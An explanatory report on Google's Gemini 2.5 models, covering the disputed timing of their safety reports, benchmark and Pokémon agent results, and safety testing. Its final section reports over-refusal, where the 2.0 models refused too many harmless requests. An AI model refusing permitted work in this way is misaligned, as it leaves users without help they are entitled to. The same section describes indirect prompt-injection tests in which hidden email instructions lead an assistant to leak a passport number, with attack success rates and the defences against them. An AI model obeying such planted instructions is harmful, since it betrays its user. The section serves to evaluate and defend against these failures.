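# The Gemini 2.5 technical report and general availability, June 2025

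## The June 2025 release and its late safety documents

Gemini 2.5 is a family of large language models from Google, trained on text, code, images, audio and video to generate replies to user input. On 17 June 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally available (GA), meaning that it calls them stable and supports them for production use. It also released a preview of a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that day and published a 70-page technical report on the family. Pro is the most capable of the three. Flash trades some quality for speed and lower cost, and Flash-Lite suits bulk work such as classifying or summarising large numbers of documents.

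By the June 2025 release, the public had been using versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro for twelve weeks, and Google had published no safety results for the first three. Critics, and later 60 British parliamentarians, accused the company of breaking promises it had made to governments.

### How the models work

Language models read and write in tokens, units such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image, and developers pay by the token. The context window is the number of input tokens a model can process at once. All three 2.5 models have a window of one million tokens, which is enough for the whole of *Moby Dick* or *Don Quixote*, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The window also holds about three hours of video, up from one hour, because Google trained the models to work with 66 tokens per frame instead of 258.

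Most earlier Gemini models began their answer immediately, which limited the computation they could spend on a hard problem. The 2.5 models first generate reasoning text, a step Google calls thinking. Google trained them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. A model may run its network tens of thousands of times before it starts its answer. The amount of thinking varies with the question, but developers can cap it with a thinking budget, a limit in tokens, to balance accuracy against time and money.

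Two design choices limit the computation the model needs. The first is a sparse mixture-of-experts network. An ordinary network uses every parameter, or learned number, to process every token. A mixture-of-experts network contains groups of parameters called experts, and a learned router sends each token to only a few of them. Google can therefore enlarge the model without a matching rise in computation per token.

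The second is distillation, which Google used for Flash and smaller models. At each point in a text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In ordinary training, a model learns only from the token that actually came next. In distillation, the small model learns to match all the probabilities from a larger "teacher" model, which carry much more information, such as whether two different words would have fitted almost equally well. Storing probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position would be too expensive, so Google keeps an approximation with only *k* entries. This still multiplies the storage and data traffic by *k*, but Google considered the gain in quality worth it.

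### From the first release to general availability

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental". In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025), chief technology officer of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called it Google's most intelligent model and said it led on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Developers could use it that day in Google AI Studio, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. Within days Google opened it to its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions according to TIME magazine.

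A model card, a short document on a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests, followed on 16 April. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that contained results from tests for dangerous capabilities. Google labels versions of Pro by month and day, so the March model is 03-25 and the previews that followed it are 05-06 and 06-05. Flash had its own previews, and the last, 05-20, appeared at Google's annual developer conference.

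The GA models were the last of these previews under new names. On 17 June, Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that Pro had not changed since 06-05 and Flash had not changed since 05-20. Developers already using the June preview of Pro only had to change the model's name in their code. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available*, Kilpatrick and Gleicher (2025) announced Flash-Lite's GA on 22 July and described it as the same underlying model as the June preview. General availability was thus a change in Google's terms of service and support. This matters for the later dispute because Google had tied its full safety report to the date of general availability.

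Google doubled Flash's input price from $0.15 to $0.30 per million tokens and cut its output price from $3.50, the preview rate with thinking, to $2.50. It also dropped the separate, lower output rate for running Flash without thinking. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick explained that the two rates had confused developers and that Google had set the original prices before it decided what Flash-Lite would be able to do.

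For developers who used thinking, the new prices are lower only when output exceeds about 15% of input. Summarising a 100,000-token document in 1,000 tokens cost 1.85 cents at the preview rate and 3.25 cents afterwards. The same job costs 1.04 cents on Flash-Lite, which charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. Thinking is off by default on Flash-Lite, unlike on the other two models, but developers can switch it on.

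### The technical report and its revisions

The report is dated 17 June, the day Google announced general availability. Google posted it in July to arXiv, an online repository of research papers, and later revised it there. It covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, as well as the older 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. It first describes the models' design and training, then gives benchmark results and examples of use, followed by a long section on safety.

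The technical report gives Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite one paragraph and no column in the main results tables. The "Flash-Lite" in those tables is the 2.0 model, in both the capability and safety comparisons, so they contain no results for the cheapest 2.5 model. In the part on dangerous capabilities, Google refers to Pro "up to version 06-05" in one place and "up to version 06-17" in another. These labels presumably mean the same model, since the GA model was identical to 06-05.

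A later version of Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) differs from the June text in a few important places. Pro's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rises from 69.0% to 74.2%, and Flash's from 55.4% to 59.3%. In the later version, Pro scores above OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which were both ahead of it in June. Both versions give the same range of dates for the test problems, so a different set of problems does not explain the rise. Google also added an experiment in which accuracy on mathematics, coding and science questions increased with the thinking budget. The introduction now includes the finding that Pro reached none of the company's thresholds for dangerous capability, a result that the June text gave only after the introduction.

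### What Google had promised

In July 2023 Google and other leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", where the scope was models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The newsletter Transformer quoted both passages in its criticism of the March release. The companies also agreed on what the reports should contain:

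- the safety evaluations they had carried out, including those for dangerous capabilities where publication was responsible;
- significant limits on performance;
- effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

In October 2023 Google accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar clause on public reporting.

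The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. (Two of the August 2025 press reports on the dispute date the summit to February.) The signatories promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also promised to be open about how they assess risk, except where openness would increase risk or expose commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). They had to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments take part in that assessment, and to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it.

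### The criticism and Google's replies

Criticism began within days of the March release. Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". Its main argument was that when companies regulate themselves, outsiders can hold them to good practice only if they publish what they do, and that without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model at all.

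Google answered on 2 April that the model had gone through "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that documents would follow. A group separate from the developers runs the assurance evaluations, which are Google's internal release tests. The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the report was missing because the model was experimental. Doshi said Google gave experimental models a limited release to gather feedback, and would publish a model card when this one went into production.

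Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* of 16 April 2025 listed tests under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for finding and handling capabilities that could cause severe harm, but gave no results from them. Google promised a separate report soon. The card's only safety figures were five automated scores relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the documentation "meager". He suggested that Google had either not finished testing before it released the model or adopted a policy of holding back results until full release (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). Google called the charge that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and said that it would publish a full technical report once per model family, with the final version.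 That schedule also worried Bankston, because specialised versions of a model can behave very differently from the model they derive from.

The campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) revived the dispute on 29 August with an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Its 60 signatories came from several parties and included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. They accused the company of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay, the thinness of the first model card and Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had tested the model. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, they wanted Google to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model, publish safety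 reports on a fixed timetable, and name every outside tester and the dates of the tests.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, as well as with UK AISI, which had received the model only after the 25 March release.

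Other AI companies were also late with safety reports. OpenAI published one for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and by the end of August xAI had not published one for Grok 4, released in July. The director of PauseAI UK said the group had chosen Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### The wording of the pledges

The White House text gives Google's "experimental" defence little support, because it attaches the duty to report to "public releases" and makes no exception for previews. A model that anyone with a free account can use is a public release in any ordinary sense, and Google's own claim to lead the benchmarks placed it within the commitment's scope. The quoted text sets no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still honours the promise, and it did eventually publish what the pledge lists. The results on dangerous capabilities came 34 days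 after release, and those on bias and automated adversarial testing came with the technical report, 84 days after release. A promise like this is much less useful to the public if it can be kept a quarter of a year late, but publishing late is less serious than refusing to publish.

Google did keep the narrower promise it made in April. The long report is dated the same day the model became generally available, although Nolan placed its publication in late June, months after the model's full release.

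Google's deadline for assessing risks under the Seoul commitments depends on what "deploying" means. If it means general availability, Google had until 17 June, and it had published its main dangerous-capability results seven weeks earlier. If it means public access, the assessment had to be complete by 25 March. Google's reading has some merit, since Pro changed between March and June and a report on the final version describes the product that businesses came to rely on. But the risks that the commitments address arise when people can use a model, and hundreds of millions could do so from about the end of March. Google's reading is weaker still for previews that became generally available unchanged. Flash was no more dangerous on 17 June than on 20 May, but under Google's definition it was deployed only on the later date, a distinction that follows the company's support policy and has little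 to do with risk. The parliamentarians' definition is better, although the commitments do not spell it out.

Google's account of having finished ordinary safety testing by 25 March is consistent, and no one has produced evidence against it. The record is less clear on whether it had finished testing for dangerous capabilities. The statement of 2 April mentioned only development and assurance evaluations. In the first model card, Google wrote that its evaluations, including the framework tests, took place "prior to release". The 9 May revision of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) omits that phrase and puts the framework tests in a separate section. There Google explained that tests of the earlier Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level, but reported that the March version had set off an early warning for its ability to help with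 cyberattacks. The edit is weak evidence that some tests came after the release, and Google may well have run all of them before it, but Google has not published their dates.

Of the commitments' clauses, Google's conduct fits the one on outside testers least well. In a background document to the letter, PauseAI treated the late report as violating the spirit of the commitments and the silence about government testing as violating their explicit terms. The clause calls for an explanation, but Google did not answer direct questions about this testing in April. The technical report gave part of this explanation by describing the outside testing and mentioning an unnamed "government body". Google named the body only in August, in reply to a journalist.

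UK AISI's late access is harder to call a breach. Under the commitments, companies agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate," and the text refers to a company's home government, which for Google is the US government. No clause entitles the British institute to access a model before release. Still, the institute could not have influenced the decision to release Pro in March. TIME gave no dates for the three firms' access, so it is unknown whether anyone outside Google tested the model before its public release.

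## What benchmarks and two Pokémon runs showed about coding, long context and agents

Google scored the Gemini 2.5 models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. For most of the Gemini scores, the model got one try at each task. According to Google's technical report, the company ran its models through the interface that outside developers use, with default settings, and averaged several trials on the smaller benchmarks. It took rival models' scores from the companies that made them or from public leaderboards.

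In June 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on seven of the eleven benchmarks in Google's comparison with six rival models. It led on code editing, expert-level questions, factual accuracy and long documents, but trailed on short programming problems, repairs to real software, competition mathematics and questions about images. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. The mathematics test, AIME 2025, has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so Pro's 88.0% is effectively equal to the 88.9% of OpenAI's o3.

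### Coding

Google used three coding benchmarks. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write Python programs that solve short problems. Aider Polyglot tests whether it can edit code in six programming languages. SWE-bench Verified uses real tasks from GitHub, a site where developers share code. The model works on these tasks as an agent, which means it takes a series of actions, such as opening files and running tests, and chooses each one based on the last result.

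| Model | LiveCodeBench | Aider Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified, single attempt | SWE-bench Verified, multiple attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.0% | 82.2% | 59.6% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4% | 56.7% | 48.9% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.7% | 16.9% | 22.3% | 34.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 72.0% | 79.6% | 69.1% | – |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.8% | 72.0% | 68.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 51.1% | 72.0% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
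| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 48.9% | 61.3% | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 70.5% | 71.6% | – | 57.6% |

Pro scored far higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and even the cheaper Flash beat the older model on all three tests. (The report gives 1.5 Pro's LiveCodeBench score as 30.5% in the text and 29.7% in the table, a small discrepancy beside Pro's gain of about 39 points.) Pro's results against rivals were more mixed. It came first on Aider but fourth on LiveCodeBench, though its revised score in the later version of the report lifts it to second, behind o4-mini. On SWE-bench it was about 13 points behind both Claude models and almost 10 behind o3.

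The SWE-bench scores are the hardest to compare, because they measure a model together with its harness, the software that gives it information and tools and carries out its actions. Each company used its own harness, and Google warns that the results "aren't directly comparable". A better search tool or a clearer error message could raise a score without any change to the model. Still, each company had a strong incentive to build a harness that suited its own model, so Pro's 13-point deficit probably reflects a real weakness, though a gap of two or three points would be little evidence of one.

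Scores also depend on whether a model gets multiple attempts. In Google's multiple-attempt mode, the harness produces several complete solutions, Gemini ranks them, and the benchmark marks the top-ranked one. This raised Pro's score from 59.6% to 67.2%. Flash gained even more, and with several attempts it slightly outscored Pro with one. The higher scores therefore partly reflect how much computation a company used on each task. Anthropic also ran attempts in parallel but picked among them with its own scoring method, so the two companies' multiple-attempt scores come from different procedures.

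Flash-Lite is missing from the technical report's tables, but Google DeepMind's web page for the 2.5 models lists its scores with thinking off and on. Thinking raises its AIME score from 49.8% to 63.1%, but adds less than a point on LiveCodeBench (33.7% to 34.3%) and Aider (26.7% to 27.1%). It lowers the single-attempt SWE-bench score from 31.6% to 27.6%. Developers who keep thinking off, the default, therefore lose little in coding but a good deal in mathematics. Even with thinking on, Flash-Lite completes only a third as many Aider tasks as Pro, but its output costs one twenty-fifth of Pro's basic price.

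Users also preferred the new models in side-by-side comparisons. On LMArena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, 2.5 Pro scored 122 points above 1.5 Pro. On the site's Elo scale, which comes from chess, a model that is *d* points ahead should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes, so a 122-point lead means winning about 67% of the time. In the site's contest for building web applications, 2.5 Pro led 1.5 Pro by more than 500 points, which means winning about 95% of the time. These votes measure users' preferences, and users may prefer code that is incorrect or insecure.

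Public benchmark questions can also leak into training data. Google removed training text that shared runs of words with the tests, and used other methods to catch close paraphrases. For LiveCodeBench, it used problems dated January to May 2025, while the models' training data stops in January.

Google also tested the models on HiddenMath-Hard, a private set of competition problems kept off the web. 1.5 Pro scored much higher on this set than on AIME 2025 (44.3% against 17.5%), but 2.5 Pro scored lower (80.5% against 88.0%). Leaked AIME questions could explain this reversal, as could heavy practice on AIME-style problems or a few wrong reference answers in the private set. The 36-point rise from 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro on the private problems is good evidence of real progress, because leakage from the web cannot explain it.

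### Long documents and video

Google used two benchmarks to test whether the model can find and use information in a window of a million tokens. The hard retrieval part of LOFT has 300 queries, which require the model to find and combine several pieces of information scattered through a long text. MRCR-V2 tests whether a model can tell near-duplicates apart. The text contains many similar requests, such as "write a poem about penguins in an archaic style", and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. Google used a version with eight closely matching items, up from four in its earlier tests.

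On LOFT, 2.5 Pro scored 87.0% on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and 69.8% at a million. On MRCR-V2 it fell from 58.0% to 16.4%, only four points above 1.5 Pro at the same length. The first figure in each pair is an average over texts of different lengths, while the second comes only from texts of a million tokens. That difference explains part of the drop on each benchmark, but it is unlikely to explain all of the steep drop on MRCR-V2.

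Flash scored 21.0% on MRCR-V2 at a million tokens, higher than Pro, although it was 11 points behind Pro on LOFT at that length. Google gives no explanation or margin of error, so Flash's lead may be chance. Both MRCR-V2 scores are low. Someone who gives Pro a very large archive can expect it to find most of the relevant passages, but not to reliably distinguish the third draft of a contract from the fifth.

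Google's comparison gives no million-token scores for the six rival models. At up to 128,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro led o3 by ten points on LOFT but by less than one on MRCR-V2. The later version of the report lists a context window of two million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the 2.5 models accept half as much text as their predecessor but make better use of it.

Google increased video capacity by using fewer tokens per frame. Its tests sampled one frame per second. At that rate, a million tokens hold about 65 minutes of video (3,900 frames) at 258 tokens per frame, or 4.2 hours (15,150 frames) at 66. Google gives a figure of about three hours, presumably because the soundtrack and the user's question also take up tokens. Frames with fewer tokens carry less detail. Google describes the results as competitive but doesn't give side-by-side scores for the two settings.

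On a test with questions about hour-long videos, 2.5 Pro scored 81.0%, 1.5 Pro 72.2%, 2.5 Flash 67.5% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 56.8%. Google writes that 2.5 Flash has overtaken 1.5 Pro, which is true of every benchmark in its main results table but not of several video tests or of speech recognition.

Google also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to find a one-second scene in a 46-minute talk and name the colour of a T-shirt that robot arms were trying to fold. It got the colour right in all three trials, gave the exact time in one, and was within three seconds in the other two. Gemini 1.5 Pro got the colour right once and was never close on the time. The test was one question about one video, so it illustrates the ability but doesn't measure its reliability.

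### Deep Research

Google's main result for non-coding agents comes from Deep Research, a product built on 2.5 Pro that searches the web over many steps and writes an answer. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by experts in many fields, rose from 7.95% in December 2024 to 26.9% in June 2025, or 32.4% with more computation.

Much of that rise must come from the underlying model, because 2.5 Pro scores 21.6% on the exam without tools. By this rough comparison, web search and planning added about five points at the ordinary setting. The exam also has definite answers, but people mostly use Deep Research for long reports, where the quality of the sources and reasoning matters as much as any single fact.

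### Gemini Plays Pokémon

The longest test of Pro as an agent was an attempt at *Pokémon Blue*, a Game Boy game in which the player explores a large map, trains creatures, solves puzzles and wins a series of battles. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming the attempt on 28 March 2025. Google's technical report devotes several pages to the project. It is best read as a case report, because it shows in detail what one system did but cannot show how often other systems would do the same.

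Zhang built the harness and describes it in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). At each step, the harness takes a screenshot and reads the game's memory, sends both to Gemini, and presses the buttons that Gemini chooses. It has four main aids:

- **Game state as text.** The harness turns the memory data into text, including the player's position and a map that fills in as the player explores. The map labels water, walls, exits and other features.
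- **Summaries.** About every 100 turns, a summary replaces the record of recent actions, and every 1,000 turns the harness compresses the summaries again.
- **A critic.** Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini reviews the play, looks for mistakes and suggests what to do next.
- **Puzzle tools.** Two more copies of Gemini have specialised instructions, one for finding routes through mazes and one for puzzles in which the player pushes boulders.

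The first run used the 03-25 version of Pro and took 813 hours. Zhang changed the harness during it. According to *is gemini now better than claude at pokemon*, a post written during the run on the forum LessWrong, Zhang gave Gemini the route-finding tool on 14 April, which let it get through a maze where it had been stuck. Zhang added the boulder tool after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in the final dungeon and slowed down on the others.

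Zhang says the interventions were general improvements, except for one hint that Gemini had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. The LessWrong post describes another exception, a direct instruction to stay on one floor and solve the maze there, but Gemini left the floor anyway.

The second run used the 05-06 version and a fixed harness. Zhang started it on 17 May, then restarted it on 22 May so that viewers could watch it alongside a similar project with Anthropic's Claude. Gemini finished in 406.5 hours, almost exactly half the time the first run took.

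At least three things besides the newer model may have made the second run faster. Gemini had both puzzle tools from the start. It also had new instructions to play as a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew of the game, which reduced some errors. Luck matters a lot in a single playthrough too, and Gemini needed 17 attempts to collect two required items in one area in the first run but 5 in the second. The second run also included a difficult optional dungeon, which would have slowed it down. With only two runs to compare, nobody can tell how much of the time saved came from the newer model.

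### Where the agent failed

Gemini could stick to a plan for a long time. After losing to one opponent in another run, it spent more than 24 hours training two creatures to win the rematch. It also took four hours to escape a trap that exists only because of a timing limit in Zhang's harness, so no guide to the game could have contained the solution. The failures are at least as informative, because Google gives few other examples of the model working for days at a time.

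Once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the window, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal, but it fits the benchmark results, where Pro was much better at retrieving facts from long texts than at harder tasks of the same length.

False statements in the context also caused trouble. In *Pokémon Blue*, the player must bring a drink to a thirsty guard. In a later remake the guard wants tea, which does not exist in the original, and Gemini spent many hours looking for it. Once such an error entered the goals and summaries, Gemini reread it at every step, and it could take a very long time to clear. Google calls this "context poisoning". Long runs depend on these summaries, and the critic did not reliably catch mistakes in them because it is the same model and sometimes introduced errors of its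 own.

Google also describes "agent panic". When its Pokémon were low on health, Gemini repeatedly wrote in its thinking text that it had to heal them or escape. Its reasoning then got worse, and it sometimes stopped using the route-finding tool. Viewers of the stream also noticed the pattern. "Panic" describes the text and the play and isn't evidence of a feeling. No one measured how often this happened, and the repetition may not have caused the bad play, because difficult situations could have produced both.

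Gemini made little use of the screen image and relied mostly on text from the game's memory. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, Gemini played about as well. Pro scored well on benchmarks of photographs and charts, but it did not do as well with Game Boy graphics.

### How much one game can show

The runs show that Pro, with enough help, can pursue a distant goal through tens of thousands of actions, but not how much of that success was due to the model itself. *Research Notes*, a LessWrong post about trials of Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on the almost identical *Pokémon Red*, stresses how heavily results depend on the harness. It reports that models from all three companies had trouble leaving the first room without a refined harness. Google's safety tests of hacking and AI research skills also depend on the harness, and a weak one could make a model look less capable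 than it is.

The game is also a poor test of unfamiliar work, because Gemini had learned a good deal about it in training and the critic's suggestions drew on that knowledge. A small neural network trained specifically for *Pokémon Red* had already beaten the game in February 2025. Zhang's project is interesting because Google had built Gemini for general use.

Comparisons with Claude are weaker still, because the two harnesses supplied different information and tools. In April Gemini was nearly twice as far into the game as Claude after about a third as many actions. Google employees publicised its progress, but Zhang asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark.

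The appendix of the technical report compares Pro with two runs of Flash in the same harness, with the same starting creature, over the early part of the game. Google found that the choice of model had a strong effect, and that Flash often failed to find even fairly simple routes. Because the harness was the same, this is better evidence about the models than the halved time of the second full run, though it still rests on very few runs. The LessWrong post estimates that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs. At the speed of the second run, ten would take about 170 days of continuous play for each model.

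## Tests of harmful answers, needless refusals, prompt injection and memorised text

Google tested whether Gemini 2.5 gives harmful answers, refuses harmless requests, follows instructions hidden by a third party, or reproduces private text from its training data. It published failure rates for its attack tests, but for ordinary policy violations it reported only changes from older models.

### How Google trained for safety

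Google's policies forbid six kinds of content: sexual abuse of children, hate speech, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Google also wants the model to help whenever the policies allow, and to refuse respectfully and without assuming bad intent when they don't.

According to its technical report, Google began safety training by filtering out data that broke its strictest policies. It then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. People and existing models wrote prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. When Gemini gave a harmful answer or refused needlessly, Google used automated methods and human editors to produce a better answer for it to learn from.

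The last stage was reinforcement learning, with rewards from two sources. A reward model, trained on people's choices between answers, predicted which answer people would prefer. A language model called a "critic" scored answers against written grading rules. Google can revise these rules without collecting new human judgements.

Developers ran automated safety tests throughout this process and used the results to decide what to fix. Scores on these tests can rise because the model has become safer or because the developers have tuned it to the tests. To guard against such tuning, the separate group that runs the assurance evaluations keeps its prompts hidden and passes only general findings back to the developers. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council uses the assurance results when deciding whether to release a model.

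### Harmful answers and needless refusals

The development tests compared each new model with a Gemini 1.5 model. A negative number means an improvement in the first three rows of this table, and a positive number means an improvement in the last two.

| Measure | 2.0 Flash against 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash against 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro against 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
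| Policy violations, multilingual text | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
| Policy violations, image inputs | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Tone | +1.5% | +7.9% | +18.4% |
| Instruction following | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro followed instructions better than its predecessor and had a better tone, but it broke the policies on English text almost as often. Both 2.5 models did worse on images.

Google attributes the rise in violations to training 2.5 to refuse less, because the 2.0 models were safer than 1.5 but refused too many harmless requests. Some rise is predictable when a model becomes more helpful, since a model that refused everything would never break a policy. The text results fit this account. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), which compares 2.5 Flash directly with 2.0 Flash, reports a 33.5% gain in instruction following alongside 8.7% more violations on text and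 12.9% more on images. But fewer refusals cannot fully explain the image results, because violations on images also rose for 2.0 Flash, which Google considered too cautious.

Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives, where the automated grader was wrong, or not egregious. The real violations were mostly replies to explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often for creative work such as historical fiction. This makes the increases less alarming, but Google does not define "egregious" or say how many answers it reviewed or what share were false positives.

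The larger problem is that Google gives no base rates. Its model cards call these scores "absolute percentage" changes, which presumably means percentage points. A fall of 0.9 points would nearly halve a violation rate of 2%, but would barely change a rate of 40%. Readers can work out only a lower limit for the base rate. English-text violations fell by 14.3% for 2.0 Flash-Lite, so if that figure is in points, 1.5 Flash must have broken the policies on at least 14.3% of the test prompts. A rate that high suggests that the prompts were deliberately difficult, in which case the results would be a poor guide to everyday use.

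The scores also shift between documents. In May, Google reported that the 05-06 version of Pro had 8.6% fewer violations than 1.5 Pro on text and 2.8% fewer on images. In June, it reported that the newer version had 0.9% fewer on text and 1.8% more on images. Google had updated the text tests in the meantime but does not mention updating the image test, so the newer version may really have been worse on images.

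Google also did not publish a separate rate of needless refusals for 2.5. Its May model card for 2.5 Pro lists them as a main limitation, along with a tone that can seem "preachy". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports them separately, with a change of +3.7% from 2.5 Pro, apparently a slight worsening, while text violations fell by 10.4%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card, from August 2026, still gives scores only as changes from the previous model.

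### Automated red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Google automated it by having Gemini models write prompts meant to draw a bad answer from the Gemini model under test. Other Gemini models scored the answers, and the attacking models used the scores to improve their next attempts. Google steered the process with its written policies, topics in the news and past problems. The system can produce thousands of useful examples an hour, and Google uses the failures it finds to build new tests and training data.

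Under this pressure, 1.5 Pro violated the dangerous-content policy in 43.5% of cases and 2.5 Pro in 24.3%. The newer model also had a lower rate of helpfulness failures, at 6.1% compared with 8.9%. On dangerous content, the violation rate was 38.3% for 1.5 Flash, 25.2% for 2.0 Flash and 26.9% for 2.5 Flash.

These are failure rates under attack, and ordinary users would see far fewer failures. They are more useful than the policy scores because they give both the starting point and the size of the change. The large fall in Pro's failure rate is compatible with its nearly flat score on English text, since this test covers only dangerous content and the violations Google found by hand mostly involved sexual or hateful material.

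The method's main weakness is that it uses Gemini as attacker, target and judge. The judge may fail to detect the same harms that the target fails to avoid, and the attackers may miss tricks that a person would try. Google also trains on the failures, so part of the improvement may be specific to this style of attack. Google also used human red teams, but the technical report gives no rates from them.

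### Hidden instructions in email

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in outside material, such as an email or a web page, to make a model act against its user. The risk grows as models become agents, because an agent can act on what it reads.

Google tested prompt injection with a simulated assistant that could read and send email. The user asks for a summary of an email that contains hidden instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the attacker a fictitious passport number that appeared earlier in the conversation. Three automated methods searched for effective attacks, and Google measured how often the best attack from each worked across 500 held-out scenarios. The figures for the 1.5 models in this table are calculated from the changes that Google reports.

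| Attack method | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

Both 2.5 models resisted every attack method better than their 1.5 predecessors, but the best attack in this test still succeeded against Pro in 63.8% of cases and against Flash in 53.6%.

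Google concludes that Pro is less resilient than Flash, and takes this as a sign that greater capability limits its defences. Pro was less resilient to Actor Critic and Beam Search, but TAP's success rate was 23 points higher against Flash than against Pro. With 500 scenarios, random variation in which ones were chosen cannot explain that gap, though luck in the search for attacks may have contributed. The exception matters because TAP needs only the model's replies, while the other two methods also use its probability scores, which an outside attacker may not have.

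Google credits the improvement to adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind collected successful attacks, paired each with a response that ignored the hidden instructions and did what the user had asked, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. It also used reinforcement learning. Google's explanation is plausible, especially since it expected a more capable model to be easier to attack. But Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 differ in many other ways, which may also have contributed to the improvement.

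The training also protected Flash unevenly on new tasks. It had included the email tool, so Shi and colleagues also tested Flash with a calendar tool that the training had left out. Beam Search never succeeded with the calendar tool, but the best TAP attack succeeded in 94.6% of cases, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.0. Success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points across both tools and all three attack methods, but that average obscures how little protection Flash had against TAP with the calendar tool.

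Testing only with old attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look more secure than it was. Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. New attacks developed against 2.5 revealed how vulnerable it still was.

Warning the model in the prompt not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8% even without adversarial training, so the warning probably provided most of the protection. It could also interfere when a user does want to share private data. The tests left out the further safeguards that Google's products have around the model.

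Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (May 2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's "most secure model family to date" and warned that no model is completely immune. Both statements are consistent with the results, but the first compares Gemini 2.5 only with earlier Gemini models.

### Later evidence on prompt injection

Comparisons with other companies' models are less favourable to Gemini. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks by the user. The organisers later found that attacks from the competition also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not been included.

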